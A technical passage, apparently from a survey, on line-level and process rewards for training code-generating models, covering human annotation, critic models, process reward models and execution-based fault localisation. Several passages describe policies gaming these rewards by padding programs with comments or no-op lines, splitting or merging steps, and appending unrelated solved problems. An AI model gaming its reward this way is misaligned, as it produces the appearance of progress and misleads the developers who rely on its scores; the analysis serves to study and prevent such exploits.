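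The formula fails when p̄ is 1 because the log-odds of 1 are infinite. One correct mark would raise a reliability to 1, one mistake would lower it to 0, and one of each would leave it undefined. The software therefore needs to cap p̄. A cap of 0.99 is still too high, because a single correct mark would then raise a reliability from 0.7 to 0.996. Wong and Tan presumably limited the step somehow, since reliabilities change by only 0.1 in their illustration.

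Even with a cap, the estimated reliability of an annotator who is correct on 80% of lines climbs towards 1 instead of settling at 0.8, because they gain four steps for every one they lose. If an annotator marks h of n check lines correctly, a simpler estimate is (h + 1) / (n + 2), which is always between 0 and 1 and approaches the true rate as n grows. A developer can calculate it separately for faulty and sound lines.

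On ordinary questions, p̄ comes from the combined vote, so annotators are rated as more reliable when they agree with the others, even when the others are wrong. Spreading the hidden checks throughout the project, instead of putting them all at the start, would limit this effect.

### What the line score rewards

After the vote, cRLHF reduces the marks to one number:

s = c / k

where c is the number of lines that count as right and k is the number of lines in the program. This score is the reward for PPO, without a separate reward model. The faulty `max_run` gets 6/7, or about 0.86. `return sum(nums)` gets 0.5, because its `def` line is right and its other line is wrong.

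The annotators marked line 2 as faulty, but the policy receives only the score, which would be the same if they had marked line 5 instead. A long program with one fatal mistake can also score high. If the other two rollouts in the group of four are correct, the mean reward is 0.84, and GRPO would give the faulty function a slightly positive advantage. PPO could do the same if its value model predicted about 0.84. A policy could also raise its score by padding the program. Seven harmless extra lines would raise the score of `max_run` from 0.86 to 0.93.

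Wong and Tan tested cRLHF on 17 public code models with between 160 million and 15 billion parameters. Ten students, from beginners to experts, did the marking as coursework. For each model, they marked four programs for each of 15 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Wong and Tan then trained each model on its own scores and compared it with the original.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
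|---|---|---|
| Models whose pass@1 rose | 8 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Average change in pass@1 | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Largest gain (InCoder-6B) | +1.6 points | +1.7 points |

InCoder-6B accounted for more than half of the total net gain on each benchmark. The other changes are mostly a few tenths of a point, about as much as a HumanEval score can vary by chance with 100 sampled programs for each of its 164 problems. Wong and Tan group the models by size to rule out random variation, but they don't report a statistical test. They acknowledge that the small amount of feedback may have limited the gains.

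A larger version of this experiment would still not show whether marking lines is worthwhile, because Wong and Tan never trained the models on a single right-or-wrong label for each of the same programs, or on test results. Since s is also a single number per program, the models might have learned just as much from those labels, with far less work. A fair trial of line labels would also have to apply each mark to the tokens it refers to. This requires a separate probability for each line, which the vote already provides.

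### Comments on quoted code and inserted bugs

A mark on line 2 shows that the line is faulty, but not why. In a critique, the annotator quotes a passage of code and comments on the problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to write critiques that help people evaluate code. The model is now old, but their method of collecting data is still useful.

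To produce training data for CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, experienced contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and checked that an existing model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on their own description. They rated each critique overall and on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or raised trivial ones. A reward model was trained on the overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained with PPO to score well on it.

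When someone inserts a bug by hand, the line label is reliable because they know which line they changed. Someone who changes `best = nums[0]` to `best = 0` in a correct `max_run` has labelled line 2 as faulty, and the two versions form a preference pair that differs in one line. McAleese and colleagues trained models to detect altered code to check whether the edits left obvious traces, and small models struggled to detect it.

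However, inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than the mistakes that models make on their own. CriticGPT also learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A policy's own failed rollouts are a better sample of its mistakes, but someone has to find the faults in them.

Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python took about 50 minutes per critique, even though they could run the code and consult manuals. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time on programs with natural errors and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the libraries that the code used.

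CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would train the best policy. When critiques are used to label lines, an invented bug penalizes correct code. If a critic correctly objects to line 2 of `max_run` and wrongly objects to line 3, the policy would be trained to avoid both. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions contained fewer invented and trivial problems than CriticGPT's own, and raters preferred them to unaided human critiques 60% of the time.

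Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when no one had identified a bug beforehand, but they agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse. Annotators of failed rollouts would probably also benefit from a description of the failure. If they are told that `max_run` returns 0 for [−2, −1], they still have to find the faulty line, but they will all be looking for the same fault.

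The study has gaps that matter for marking lines. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. They also assumed, without testing, that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy.

### Human and model bug-finding in 2026

Models have become much better at finding bugs since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Reviewers caught 500 of the bugs before the project accepted the change and missed the other 500, which developers fixed later. A model reads each change without being told that the change contains a bug, and lists the problems it finds in order of severity. Three other models vote on whether any of the top five describes the known bug.

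| Reviewer | Bugs caught in review | Bugs missed in review | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The table shows that Claude Opus 5 can find nearly two thirds of the bugs that got past human reviewers in these projects, and that each review takes about ten minutes and costs about $3. It does not show that the model is a better reviewer than a person, because the figures for people result from how Yang and colleagues chose the bugs. An earlier version, Claude Opus 4.6, caught 47.7% of all the bugs in February 2026, five months before.

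The models did best on bugs visible in the changed code, like the fault in `max_run`. They did worse on large changes and on bugs that require knowledge of the rest of the project. On two large company codebases, their performance fell by up to 25.5%. People were better than models at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. A developer with a limited budget for human annotators might therefore assign them the problems that require knowledge of the project and leave short, self-contained functions to models.

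These figures don't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them matches the known bug. The others may be real bugs too. In *Active-SWE* (2026), only 9.6% of the valid bugs that GPT-5.5 reported matched a bug already on record, compared with 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. *PROBE* (2026) also concludes that coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. A developer who counts every unlisted finding as false will penalise critics for reporting real bugs.

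Someone still has to check the unlisted findings. In *Active-SWE*, human experts and two model judges gave a set of reported bugs almost the same overall rating (68%, 69% and 70%). This suggests that a model could do much of the checking, although similar totals don't prove that the experts and models accepted the same bugs.

Showing a model's findings to human annotators can backfire. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which model-written reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) mentions an open-source study in which developers rejected most of the comments that agents made. It is safer for annotators to mark the lines before seeing the model's marks, then re-examine any line on which the two differ.

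None of this work measures how often a reviewer marks exactly the right line. A reviewer who reported that `max_run` fails on negative numbers would count as having found the bug, even if they wrongly marked line 3.

### Training on written feedback

A model can also learn from a written critique without anyone turning it into a reward. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried this with the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen-Mono. They took MBPP problems for which every sampled program had failed the tests. For each problem, a hired annotator chose a program that looked easy to fix and wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to correct it, without giving whole lines of code.

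For `max_run`, "Start `best` at the first number" would break the instructions because it omits the reason. An acceptable version would be "The function returns 0 when all the numbers are negative, because `best` starts at 0; it should start at the first number."

The annotators also repaired the program with as few edits as possible. Chen and colleagues kept an example only if the repair passed all the tests, the feedback was correct and the edits were small. This left 195 examples, which took an average of 27 minutes and cost an average of $23 each. Comparing each program with its repair shows which lines changed, so the examples provide tested line labels as well as explanations, although Chen and colleagues didn't use them that way.

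The researchers trained one copy of the model on 44 of the examples to repair programs by following feedback. This copy then repaired failed programs for other tasks, using the annotators' feedback on each. For 78 of those tasks, at least one repair passed the tests. The researchers then trained another copy of the original model on these 78 repairs, without the feedback, and tested it on 100 new tasks.

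| Training data | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% |
| Repairs based on a model's feedback | 19% to 25% |
| Repairs written by the annotators | 33% |
| Model-written repairs based on human feedback | 36% |

The gain of 10 points is large for 78 programs, but most of it seems to come from correct programs that resemble the model's own. The annotators' repairs alone gave 33%, and a gap of 3 points on 100 tasks could easily be chance. The reference solutions may have done badly because their style was less like the model's own.

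The feedback did help the repairs themselves. Before any training, at least one of ten attempts succeeded on 13.8% of tasks with the right feedback, compared with 4.0% with feedback meant for another program. Repairs succeeded less often when the feedback covered several bugs, so annotators should probably describe each bug separately. Model feedback did poorly because the model that wrote it, a version of GPT-3.5, often called faulty code correct or restated the task. That result is weak evidence about feedback from current models.

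### Code-review comments as existing annotations

Programmers already comment on particular lines when they review one another's code, and public projects keep these comments along with the revisions that followed. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, used 176,616 such cases in nine programming languages, each containing the submitted code, a reviewer's comment and the revised code.

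Most review comments are not about bugs. Yang and colleagues collected 1.4 million comment threads and used simple rules to discard those written by bots, very short ones and others unlikely to be useful. They then sampled 8,639 of the remaining threads and had a model remove comments about style, naming and other matters. Only 865 of the sampled threads, about 10%, described a bug that a developer later addressed. The researchers checked 40 bugs from their finished collection by hand and found that 37 were real and detectable from the available information.

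The comments can also be unclear about which code they refer to. In *Following Dragons* (2026), a researcher tried to identify the function that each of 117 security-related comments referred to, and succeeded for only 41. A comment attached to one line may concern code elsewhere. The revision can also help locate the fault, because the changed lines are more likely to contain it, but it may include unrelated changes.

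Ben Sghaier and colleagues give the example of a comment that calls code "unnecessarily complex and not well-written" without suggesting an improvement. To train a model to write more useful comments, they gave each generated comment to a second model, which tried to revise the code accordingly. The closer this revision was to the programmer's actual revision, the higher the reward. With this reward, the median score for overlap with the wording of human comments rose from 7.05 to 8.67 out of 100. This is weak evidence that the comments improved, because a good comment can use entirely different words.

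A developer could filter human comments the same way. A model tries to repair the program with and without each comment, and the developer keeps the comments that make the repair more likely to pass the tests. For `max_run`, the developer would probably keep "This fails when every number is negative" and discard "this looks fragile".

Yang and colleagues found roughly as many bugs that reviewers had missed as bugs that reviewers had caught, so the lack of a review comment is poor evidence that a line is correct. A model trained to treat every uncommented line as correct would also learn to miss the bugs that reviewers missed. It is safer to leave those lines unlabelled and to take examples of correct code from lines that a tested repair left unchanged.

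## Labelling lines automatically and training a model to score them

Hand labelling is too slow to cover a training run. The annotators who wrote feedback for Chen and colleagues in 2023 needed 27 minutes per program. Developers have therefore used models and tests to label lines, by completing partial programs, rewriting single lines of correct programs, or quoting the code that caused a failure. They then train a process reward model (PRM) on the labels to score the lines of new programs during reinforcement learning.

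### Completing partial programs

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, cut a program after a given line and had the policy complete the prefix up to 20 times. They labelled the prefix +1 if any completed program passed all the unit tests, meaning that the policy could still finish it correctly, and −1 otherwise.

Adding lines can't fix a program that is already beyond repair, so the labels should change from +1 to −1 only once. Dai and colleagues find where the change occurs by binary search. They test the middle line first, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. The table shows the search on the faulty `max_run` with a capable policy.

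| Probe | Lines kept | A completion that passes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Lines 5 and 6 as before, then `return best if best > 0 else max(nums)` | +1 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | `return best if best > 0 else max(nums)` | +1 |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | None | −1 |

Lines 1 to 6 get +1 and line 7 gets −1. An annotator following the rules for hand labels would leave line 7 unmarked, but the −1 is correct by the automatic label's own definition. A later line can still correct for starting `best` at 0 until `return best` makes that impossible.

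Three probes need at most 60 completions, while labelling all seven lines separately would need up to 140. The difference grows with program length, and a 100-line program needs at most seven probes, or 140 completions instead of up to 2,000. Even so, labelling one short program can take 60 completions, nearly as many as four rounds of ordinary GRPO training on the same task with groups of 16 rollouts.

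A weaker policy would produce different labels. If it never generates the special case for negative numbers, the search fails at line 4, then at line 2, and succeeds at line 1. Line 2 correctly gets −1, but lines 3 to 7 also get −1, although they all belong in the repaired function. The labels therefore depend on the policy's ability as well as on the program, and they go out of date as the policy learns new ways to recover from a bad start.

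Chance also affects the labels. If each completion succeeds with probability q, at least one of 20 succeeds with probability

P(label is +1) = 1 − (1 − q)²⁰

The chance of at least one successful completion is 88% for q = 10%, but only 33% for q = 2%. A prefix that the policy can finish one time in 50 would therefore get −1 two thirds of the time. Raising the chance of a success from 33% to 90% would take 114 completions. A false −1 does the most harm at the first probe, because the search then checks only earlier lines and every line from the middle onward keeps the wrong label.

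*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the quality of a prefix as the probability q itself, which a developer can only estimate from a limited number of completions. Recording how many completions pass, rather than whether any does, would help with `max_run`. Suppose 60% pass after line 1, 15% after line 2, 10% after line 6 and none after line 7. The yes-or-no label changes at line 7, but the success rate falls most at line 2, where the fault is. With 20 completions per line, a fall of 45 points would stand out, but one of 5 points would not. The drawback is that a developer has to run all 20 completions after every line and can't use the binary search.

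Developers can also try to correct noisy labels afterwards. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) combines each sampled label with the PRM's confidence and corrects the labels over several rounds of training. On reasoning problems, this raised the F1 score for judging individual steps by up to 27 points over training on the uncorrected labels. A gain that large suggests sampled labels can be very noisy.

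### Rewriting one line of a correct program

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a correct program instead. A teacher model rewrites one line at a time, and each rewrite is meant either to change what the line does (a mutation) or to preserve it (a refactoring). The system, PRLCoder, then runs the original program with the rewritten line in place. If the tests pass, the program up to and including that line becomes a positive example, and if they fail, a negative one. The PRM is not given the lines after it.

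Here are four possible rewrites of a correct `max_run`, which starts `best` at the first number in the list.

| Original line | Rewritten line | Test result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `best = nums[0]` | `best = 0` | Fails on [−2, −1] | Negative |
| `best = nums[0]` | `best = float("-inf")` | Passes | Positive |
| `cur = 0` | `cur = -5` | Passes | Positive |
| `best = nums[0]` | `top = nums[0]` | Crashes | Negative |

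The first two labels are correct. The third is too, because `cur` can safely start at any value that isn't positive. The fourth is misleading, because a program can call the variable `top` as long as later lines use the same name, and the PRM's input doesn't include those lines.

PRLCoder labels the first two lines of the faulty `max_run` as a negative example, because the original remaining lines don't repair the fault. The binary search, which used a capable policy's completions, gave the same two lines +1 because other remaining lines could repair it. Anyone who combines datasets of line labels should check how each one defines its labels.

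In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the teacher was DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and the correct programs came from 374 MBPP problems. These programs yielded 8,401 examples, 4,732 positive and 3,669 negative. Ye and colleagues noticed that some rewritten lines passed the tests despite containing errors, so they had a model write more tests, meant to cover every path through each program.

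### Having a model quote the faulty code

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to locate faults. For code, GPT-4o receives the task, the program and the test result. If a test failed, it also receives that test and its error output. It reasons about the program, writes a critique and quotes the passages it criticises or praises. Each token in a criticised passage gets a reward of −1, each token in a praised passage gets +1 and every other token gets 0.

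GPT-4o labelled roughly 9,000 programs this way, at a quarter of a cent each. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learned from these labels to write its own critique and quote passages, given only the task and the program. It then labels every rollout during reinforcement learning.

If GPT-4o is shown that `max_run` returned 0 for [−2, −1], it will probably quote `best = 0`. The quotation has to match the program exactly and be long enough to identify one place. The shorter quotation `= 0` would also match line 3.

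The methods disagree about which lines of `max_run` are wrong.

| Method | Lines it would mark as wrong |
|---|---|
| Completions by a policy that can work around the fault | 7 |
| Completions by a policy that can't | 2 to 7 |
| Rewriting line 2 of a correct version | 2 |
| Quoting, with the failed test as a guide | Probably 2 |

Completion has the advantage over the other methods of labelling the policy's own failed programs without needing a reference solution or a stronger model. PRLCoder's faults are instead produced by a teacher model. Ye and colleagues report that these faults overlap considerably in kind with the errors in the base model's programs, but the training data will have no labels for a kind of fault that the teacher never produces, such as an empty starting value.

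### How accurate the trained scorers are

PRLCoder's first PRM classified 76% of test examples correctly, including 84% of the positive ones but only 65% of the negative ones. If those rates held for the lines of `max_run`, the PRM would flag the faulty line 65% of the time and about one of the six sound lines. Only 40% of its flags would be on the faulty line, because faulty lines are much rarer in most programs than in the test set, where nearly half the examples are negative.

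Newer models have not obviously improved on that. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a PRM to judge a model's steps in working out a test that exposes a bug. It was right on 77% of the steps whose labels people had verified. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but roughly one judgement in four was wrong in both cases.

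For Text2Grad, three annotators per dataset checked samples of 100 critiques and accepted the marked passages in 94% of the code samples. This figure probably overstates how often people would have marked the same passages themselves, because accepting an existing mark is easier than placing one. A stricter measure compares the reward model with GPT-4o token by token. GPT-4o had criticised 84% of the tokens that the reward model criticised, and the reward model found 71% of the tokens that GPT-4o criticised.

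Labels are more reliable when they are based on direct evidence of where a fault is. In a small audit reported in *BoostAPR* (2026), labels taken from an error's stack trace agreed with human labels more often than labels from a rule of thumb did.

### Turning line scores into rewards

Dai and colleagues used their PRM in two ways. The first adds a reward at the end of every line. For a program with T lines, the total is

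R = R_tests + λ · (1/T) · Σₘ PRM(lines 1 to m)

where R_tests is the all-or-nothing test reward and each PRM score lies roughly between −1 and 1. The weight λ is 0.25 for a program that fails and 0.025 for one that passes. The line scores therefore matter mainly when the tests give the policy nothing to learn from. A failing program can earn at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so no pattern of line scores can rank a wrong program above a correct one. Masud and colleagues give similar advice in their survey, which is to use process rewards only as a supplement and keep them aligned with the final tests.

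Suppose the PRM reproduces the binary search's labels, which are +1 for lines 1 to 6 of `max_run` and −1 for line 7. The average is 5/7, so the faulty function gets a reward of 0.18. The tokens in line 2 get credit for the scores from line 2 onward, which total +0.14. If the value model had predicted less than that, PPO would make the faulty 0 more likely. With the weaker policy's labels, the same tokens would get −0.21, and PPO would probably make the 0 less likely.

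The second use is to start PPO's value model as a copy of the PRM, which has already learned to predict something very similar. In this case the line scores never enter the reward, so the policy can't gain by exploiting them.

Text2Grad has no separate test reward. It runs PPO directly on the token rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wang and colleagues argue that marking the right place makes the signal stronger as well as more precise. PPO often discounts a reward for each token between it and the token receiving credit. With a discount factor of 0.95 per token, a reward counts 2.8 times as much at the faulty token as it would if it arrived 20 tokens later. A developer who doesn't discount rewards within a program would get a more precise signal but not a stronger one.

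A score also has to mean the same thing early and late in a program. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested a scorer that reads the unfinished work of coding agents and predicts whether they will succeed. Its average score for the same 500 rollouts rose from 0.43 after 10 steps to 0.85 after 100, although their eventual results were the same. An agent rewarded for each increase would gain reward just by taking more steps. The scorer can still compare rollouts at the same step, so it works better as a value estimate than as a reward.

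### What the line scores added

Dai and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and ByteDance's internal Doubao-Lite, on about 30,000 coding problems, among other tasks. All runs used PPO and test rewards. The table shows pass@1.

| Use of the PRM | Qwen: HumanEval | Qwen: MBPP | Qwen: LiveCodeBench | Doubao: HumanEval | Doubao: MBPP | Doubao: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
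| None | 73.8% | 62.4% | 27.5% | 65.1% | 61.9% | 28.2% |
| Value model only | 75.4% | 63.1% | 29.6% | 69.8% | 63.3% | 28.2% |
| Line rewards only | 76.0% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 70.0% | 62.1% | 28.9% |
| Both | 74.3% | 65.4% | 30.1% | 70.9% | 63.8% | 29.8% |

For Qwen on LiveCodeBench, using the PRM both to provide line rewards and to initialize the value model added 2.6 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning had added the same amount, raising the score from 24.9% to 27.5%. But initializing the value model from the PRM, without line rewards, added 2.1 points. For Doubao-Lite, the same step added nothing on LiveCodeBench and 4.7 points on HumanEval. Differences of a point between the rows may be noise, and neither use of the PRM is clearly better in the table.

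The results only partly support the argument for line rewards, which is that they help when every program fails. Qwen improved most on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, from 60.9% to 66.3%, and hardly at all on the hard ones, from 1.4% to 1.7%. Doubao-Lite improved on medium problems, from 7.2% to 12.0%, but not on easy or hard ones. A PRM that learns from completions can help little on a problem that the policy can't solve from any starting point, because every prefix gets −1.

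Program length made a clearer difference. The PRM consistently helped when responses were longer than 100 tokens, but had a neutral or slightly negative effect on shorter ones. `max_run` has only about 60 tokens, so line scores are probably not worth collecting for functions that short. In a short program, even a penalty on the whole text applies only to tokens near the fault.

The choice of training examples mattered as much as the method. Dai and colleagues trained Doubao-Lite with PRMs trained on different parts of their data.

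| Programs used to train the PRM | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
|---|---|
| All | 26.9% |
| All except those for tasks where every program was beyond repair | 27.8% |
| Only those for tasks with mixed results | 26.9% |
| Only failed programs with a correct beginning | 29.8% |

Without any PRM, the model scored 28.2%. A PRM trained on all the data therefore made the policy worse, and only the strictest selection made it better. Labels change partway through only in programs like `max_run`, which fail but have a beginning that the policy can complete correctly. A PRM can learn from the other programs to tell easy tasks from hard ones without learning anything about individual lines. More examples per task kept improving the result within the selected data.

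These gains also took more computing than the comparison suggests. The labelled programs came from four stages of the ordinary training run, and the PRM began as that run's value model. A developer therefore has to finish one full run and label its programs before starting the improved run. Spending that computing time on more rollouts instead might have produced part of the same gain.

PRLCoder's gains are harder to assess. The February 2025 version tested a small model, the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+, on 100 MBPP problems. The paper reports an improvement over outcome rewards of 5.1% in one place and 4.4% in another. Neither figure is for pass@1, on which PRLCoder scored 18.7%, below the best outcome reward model's 20.1%. With 80 attempts per problem, PRLCoder scored higher, at 63.8% against 62.0%, a difference of about two problems. Ye and colleagues also caution that their PRM and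 the rewards based on test results used different training data, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

The final version, published in November 2025, is almost a new study. It uses DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, a 6.7-billion-parameter policy and APPS+, a cleaned set of 7,413 problems. With PPO and line scores, the policy reached 35.2%, slightly below the 36.1% of StepCoder, an earlier system that trains on test results. With DPO on preference pairs made from the same kind of rewritten line, it reached 36.7%. Ye and colleagues took StepCoder's figure from its own paper, where the test set may have been a different random quarter of the problems. They also didn't train with DPO on pairs of whole programs, so some of the improvement may come from DPO rather than the line-level labels.

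Text2Grad reported a larger gain. The table gives the average pass@1 on HumanEval, MBPP and harder versions of both, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Training | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| PPO with one reward per program | 62.5% |
| PPO with a process reward model | 60.3% |
| Text2Grad without reasoning before the marks | 59.2% |
| Text2Grad | 66.1% |

Marked passages helped only when GPT-4o had reasoned about the program before choosing them. Without that reasoning, training on the marks made the policy worse. Text2Grad's advantage was smaller with a second base model, Mistral-7B, where it averaged 45.3% compared with 42.9% for DPO. Training took 11% longer.

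The comparison doesn't establish that marks are better than tests. The PPO baseline seems to have used a learned reward model rather than test results, although every training problem came with tests. GPT-4o also received the test results before it marked anything, so some of what the policy learned from the marks came from the tests.

Labelling a few important passages can work better than labelling most of the text. In Text2Grad's experiments on summarising text, labelling a few important passages led to a score of 0.291 for overlap with human summaries, compared with 0.196 when about 70% of the tokens were labelled. Labels from people gave a score of 0.286, almost the same as labels from GPT-4o.

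### Scoring blocks and functions

Using lines as the unit may cause some of the trouble. In the final version of PRLCoder, the teacher could also rewrite a whole block of statements at a time. With DPO, pairs made from blocks raised pass@1 from 36.7% to 38.8%. Ye and colleagues think lines gave a weaker result because many of them hardly matter and so add noise to the training data, and because the reward model judges late lines poorly when so much code comes before them. In `max_run`, `for x in nums:` is neither right nor wrong alone, but a block of lines 4 to 6 would contain a complete idea.

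In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) treat a whole function as a step. They prompt the model to divide its program into short functions, each with a description. They estimate a partial program's score from the share of its completions that pass the tests. Because these estimates are noisy, they give each one an adjustable correction, which they tune using the test results of finished programs. They train the PRM for one update on the corrected scores, measure how well it then predicts those test results, and adjust the corrections to improve that prediction.

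The PRM was used to choose the best of eight programs, not to supply rewards for training. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.1% without it and 80.9% with it. A reward model that scored whole programs reached 79.4%, and a PRM that scored each line reached 78.1%. Leaving out the corrections lowered the score by only 0.7 points, or about one problem. On 454 problems with four other base models, FunPRM scored 0.9 to 2.7 points higher than the whole-program reward model.

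Treating each function as a step avoids hundreds of separate line scores in a long program, but it makes the labels coarse again. `max_run` is a single function, so its only step score would apply to the whole program. Zhang and colleagues found that models solved even some hard problems with just one function.

### Padding, merging and other exploits

Rewarding every line encourages the policy to write more lines. Dai and colleagues divide the sum of the line scores by T to discourage this. Without the division, the faulty `max_run` would have earned 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, more than the 1.175 for a correct program of the same length, and the policy could have earned still more by adding lines.

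The policy could still exploit the PRM by writing comments, which are easier to produce than correct code. A comment never makes a program harder to complete, so a comment-only line normally gets the same +1 as the line before it. Adding seven comment lines above line 7 of `max_run` would raise its average score from 0.71 to 0.86. The second fix was to label every comment 0 when training the PRM. Ye and colleagues instead told the policy not to write comments.

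Neither fix is complete. A pointless statement such as `nums = nums` isn't a comment, so it would still get +1. And if T counts comment lines, as the formula implies, adding comments can now shrink a penalty. With the weaker policy's labels, the average for `max_run` is −0.71, and seven comments would bring it to −0.36. Counting only lines of code in T would prevent that. At a weight of 0.25, these tricks add little reward compared with passing the tests, but when every program in a batch fails, the line scores may be the only difference between their rewards.

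Dividing by the number of steps creates the opposite incentive. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model earned rewards for the steps of its solutions to mathematics problems. When the reward was based on the average step score, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps that were easy to get right. With a different reward, also divided by the number of steps, it put the whole solution into one step and scored 1 out of 1. In runs without strict format rules, it appended unrelated problems that it had already solved. A model writing Python could similarly join statements with semicolons or add a correct function that nobody asked for. Counting statements instead of lines would stop the first trick, and checking for unused functions would catch the second.

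*Cliff* (2026), a method that bases rewards on the position of a rollout's first mistake, works out when extra length can pay. Each token in a correct rollout has an advantage of A − b, and each token before the first mistake in a wrong one has λA − b. Here λ is the share of credit for a sound beginning, and b is a small amount subtracted from both. A correct rollout always earns more in total than a wrong one if

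λ < L_correct / L_max

where L_correct is the length of a correct rollout and L_max is the greatest length allowed. In the experiments this ratio was about 0.3. To make sure that a wrong rollout can't gain anything by lengthening its sound beginning, λ also has to be no greater than b/A. With b at about 0.05 and A at, say, 0.5, that means at most 0.1. The main experiments set λ to 0, which gives a sound beginning no credit at all.

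*Cliff* treats the stricter limit as optional, since a longer correct beginning is worth rewarding if the added lines make real progress. The judge that finds the first mistake then has to distinguish progress from padding. Unit tests can't make that distinction for code, because adding `nums = nums` to a correct `max_run` doesn't change any test result.

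## Using program execution to find the lines to blame

Besides a pass or fail result, running a program produces error messages with line numbers, a record of which lines ran, and the value of every variable at every step. Developers can turn these into line labels without hiring annotators or training a process reward model. How precise the labels are depends on how the program fails. A crash comes with a line number, but `max_run` finishes normally and returns a wrong number, so no error message gives a line number.

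### Error messages and lines that never ran

The 2023 system *RLTF* penalises the line that an error message names. An index out of range, an undefined name or a division by zero leads to a penalty on one line. Timeouts and runaway recursion lead to a penalty on the whole program, because they rarely come from a single line. A few errors with no clear location, such as an unclosed triple quote, lead to none. In a program of T tokens, each token of a faulty line with L tokens gets

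−0.3 · T / L

so the line's total penalty is as large as a penalty of −0.3 on every token in the program.

An error message gives the line where the program stopped, which isn't always the line that needs repair. If line 2 of `max_run` were `best = None`, the program would crash in line 6, because `max` can't compare `None` with a number. RLTF would then penalise line 6. The actual fault in `max_run` raises no error, so RLTF has only its rewards for the whole program, which apply equally to the 0 in line 2 and to everything else.

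The line penalties made little difference in RLTF's tests, which used a 770-million-parameter model on APPS, a large set of programming problems. The share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 1.37% to 1.41%, and the share solved within 1,000 attempts from 18.3% to 19.3%.

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to more tools. The researchers map each finding from a linter, which checks code for common mistakes, and from a robot simulator to the tokens responsible. They spread unit-test results evenly over the code because they can't tell which tokens caused them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP. On 80 robot-programming tasks, its Python errors fell from 77 to 11, and the number of tasks it solved rose from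 0 to 14. The rewards themselves may account for most of the gain, because the researchers didn't train a model on the same rewards without the mapping. They list that experiment as future work.

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses execution to find lines that never ran. These lines can't have affected the test results, so StepCoder masks their tokens so that they get no update. In one example from APPS, a single test input runs only 75% of the reference solution. StepCoder also uses a curriculum in which the policy first completes the end of a reference solution and gradually has to write more of the program itself. The full system reached a pass@1 of 36.1% on APPS+, compared with 35.5% without masking, 34.6% without the curriculum and 31.7% with ordinary PPO.

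Masking does nothing for `max_run`, because every line runs on any non-empty list. A developer could go further and compare the lines that run on failing tests with those that run on passing tests. One standard measure, the Ochiai score, rates how suspicious a line is by

s = f / √( F · (f + p) )

where F is the number of failing tests, f is the number of failing tests that run the line, and p is the number of passing tests that run it. The four tests of `max_run` include one failure, and all four run every line of the body, so every line scores 1/√4 = 0.5. The score would work better if the function had a separate branch that returned 0 for all-negative lists. That branch would run only on the failing test and score 1.

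Ties like the one in `max_run` are common. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tried to locate the fault in 488 failed programs written by three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. With the tests a user would see, the Ochiai score gave a usable location for only 9.0% of the programs, mainly because many of them passed all the visible tests. With a much larger test suite, the share rose to 36.3%. For most of the rest, the most suspicious lines spanned more than 60% of the function. The 36.3% figure is more relevant to training, because developers can use every available test when they train a model.

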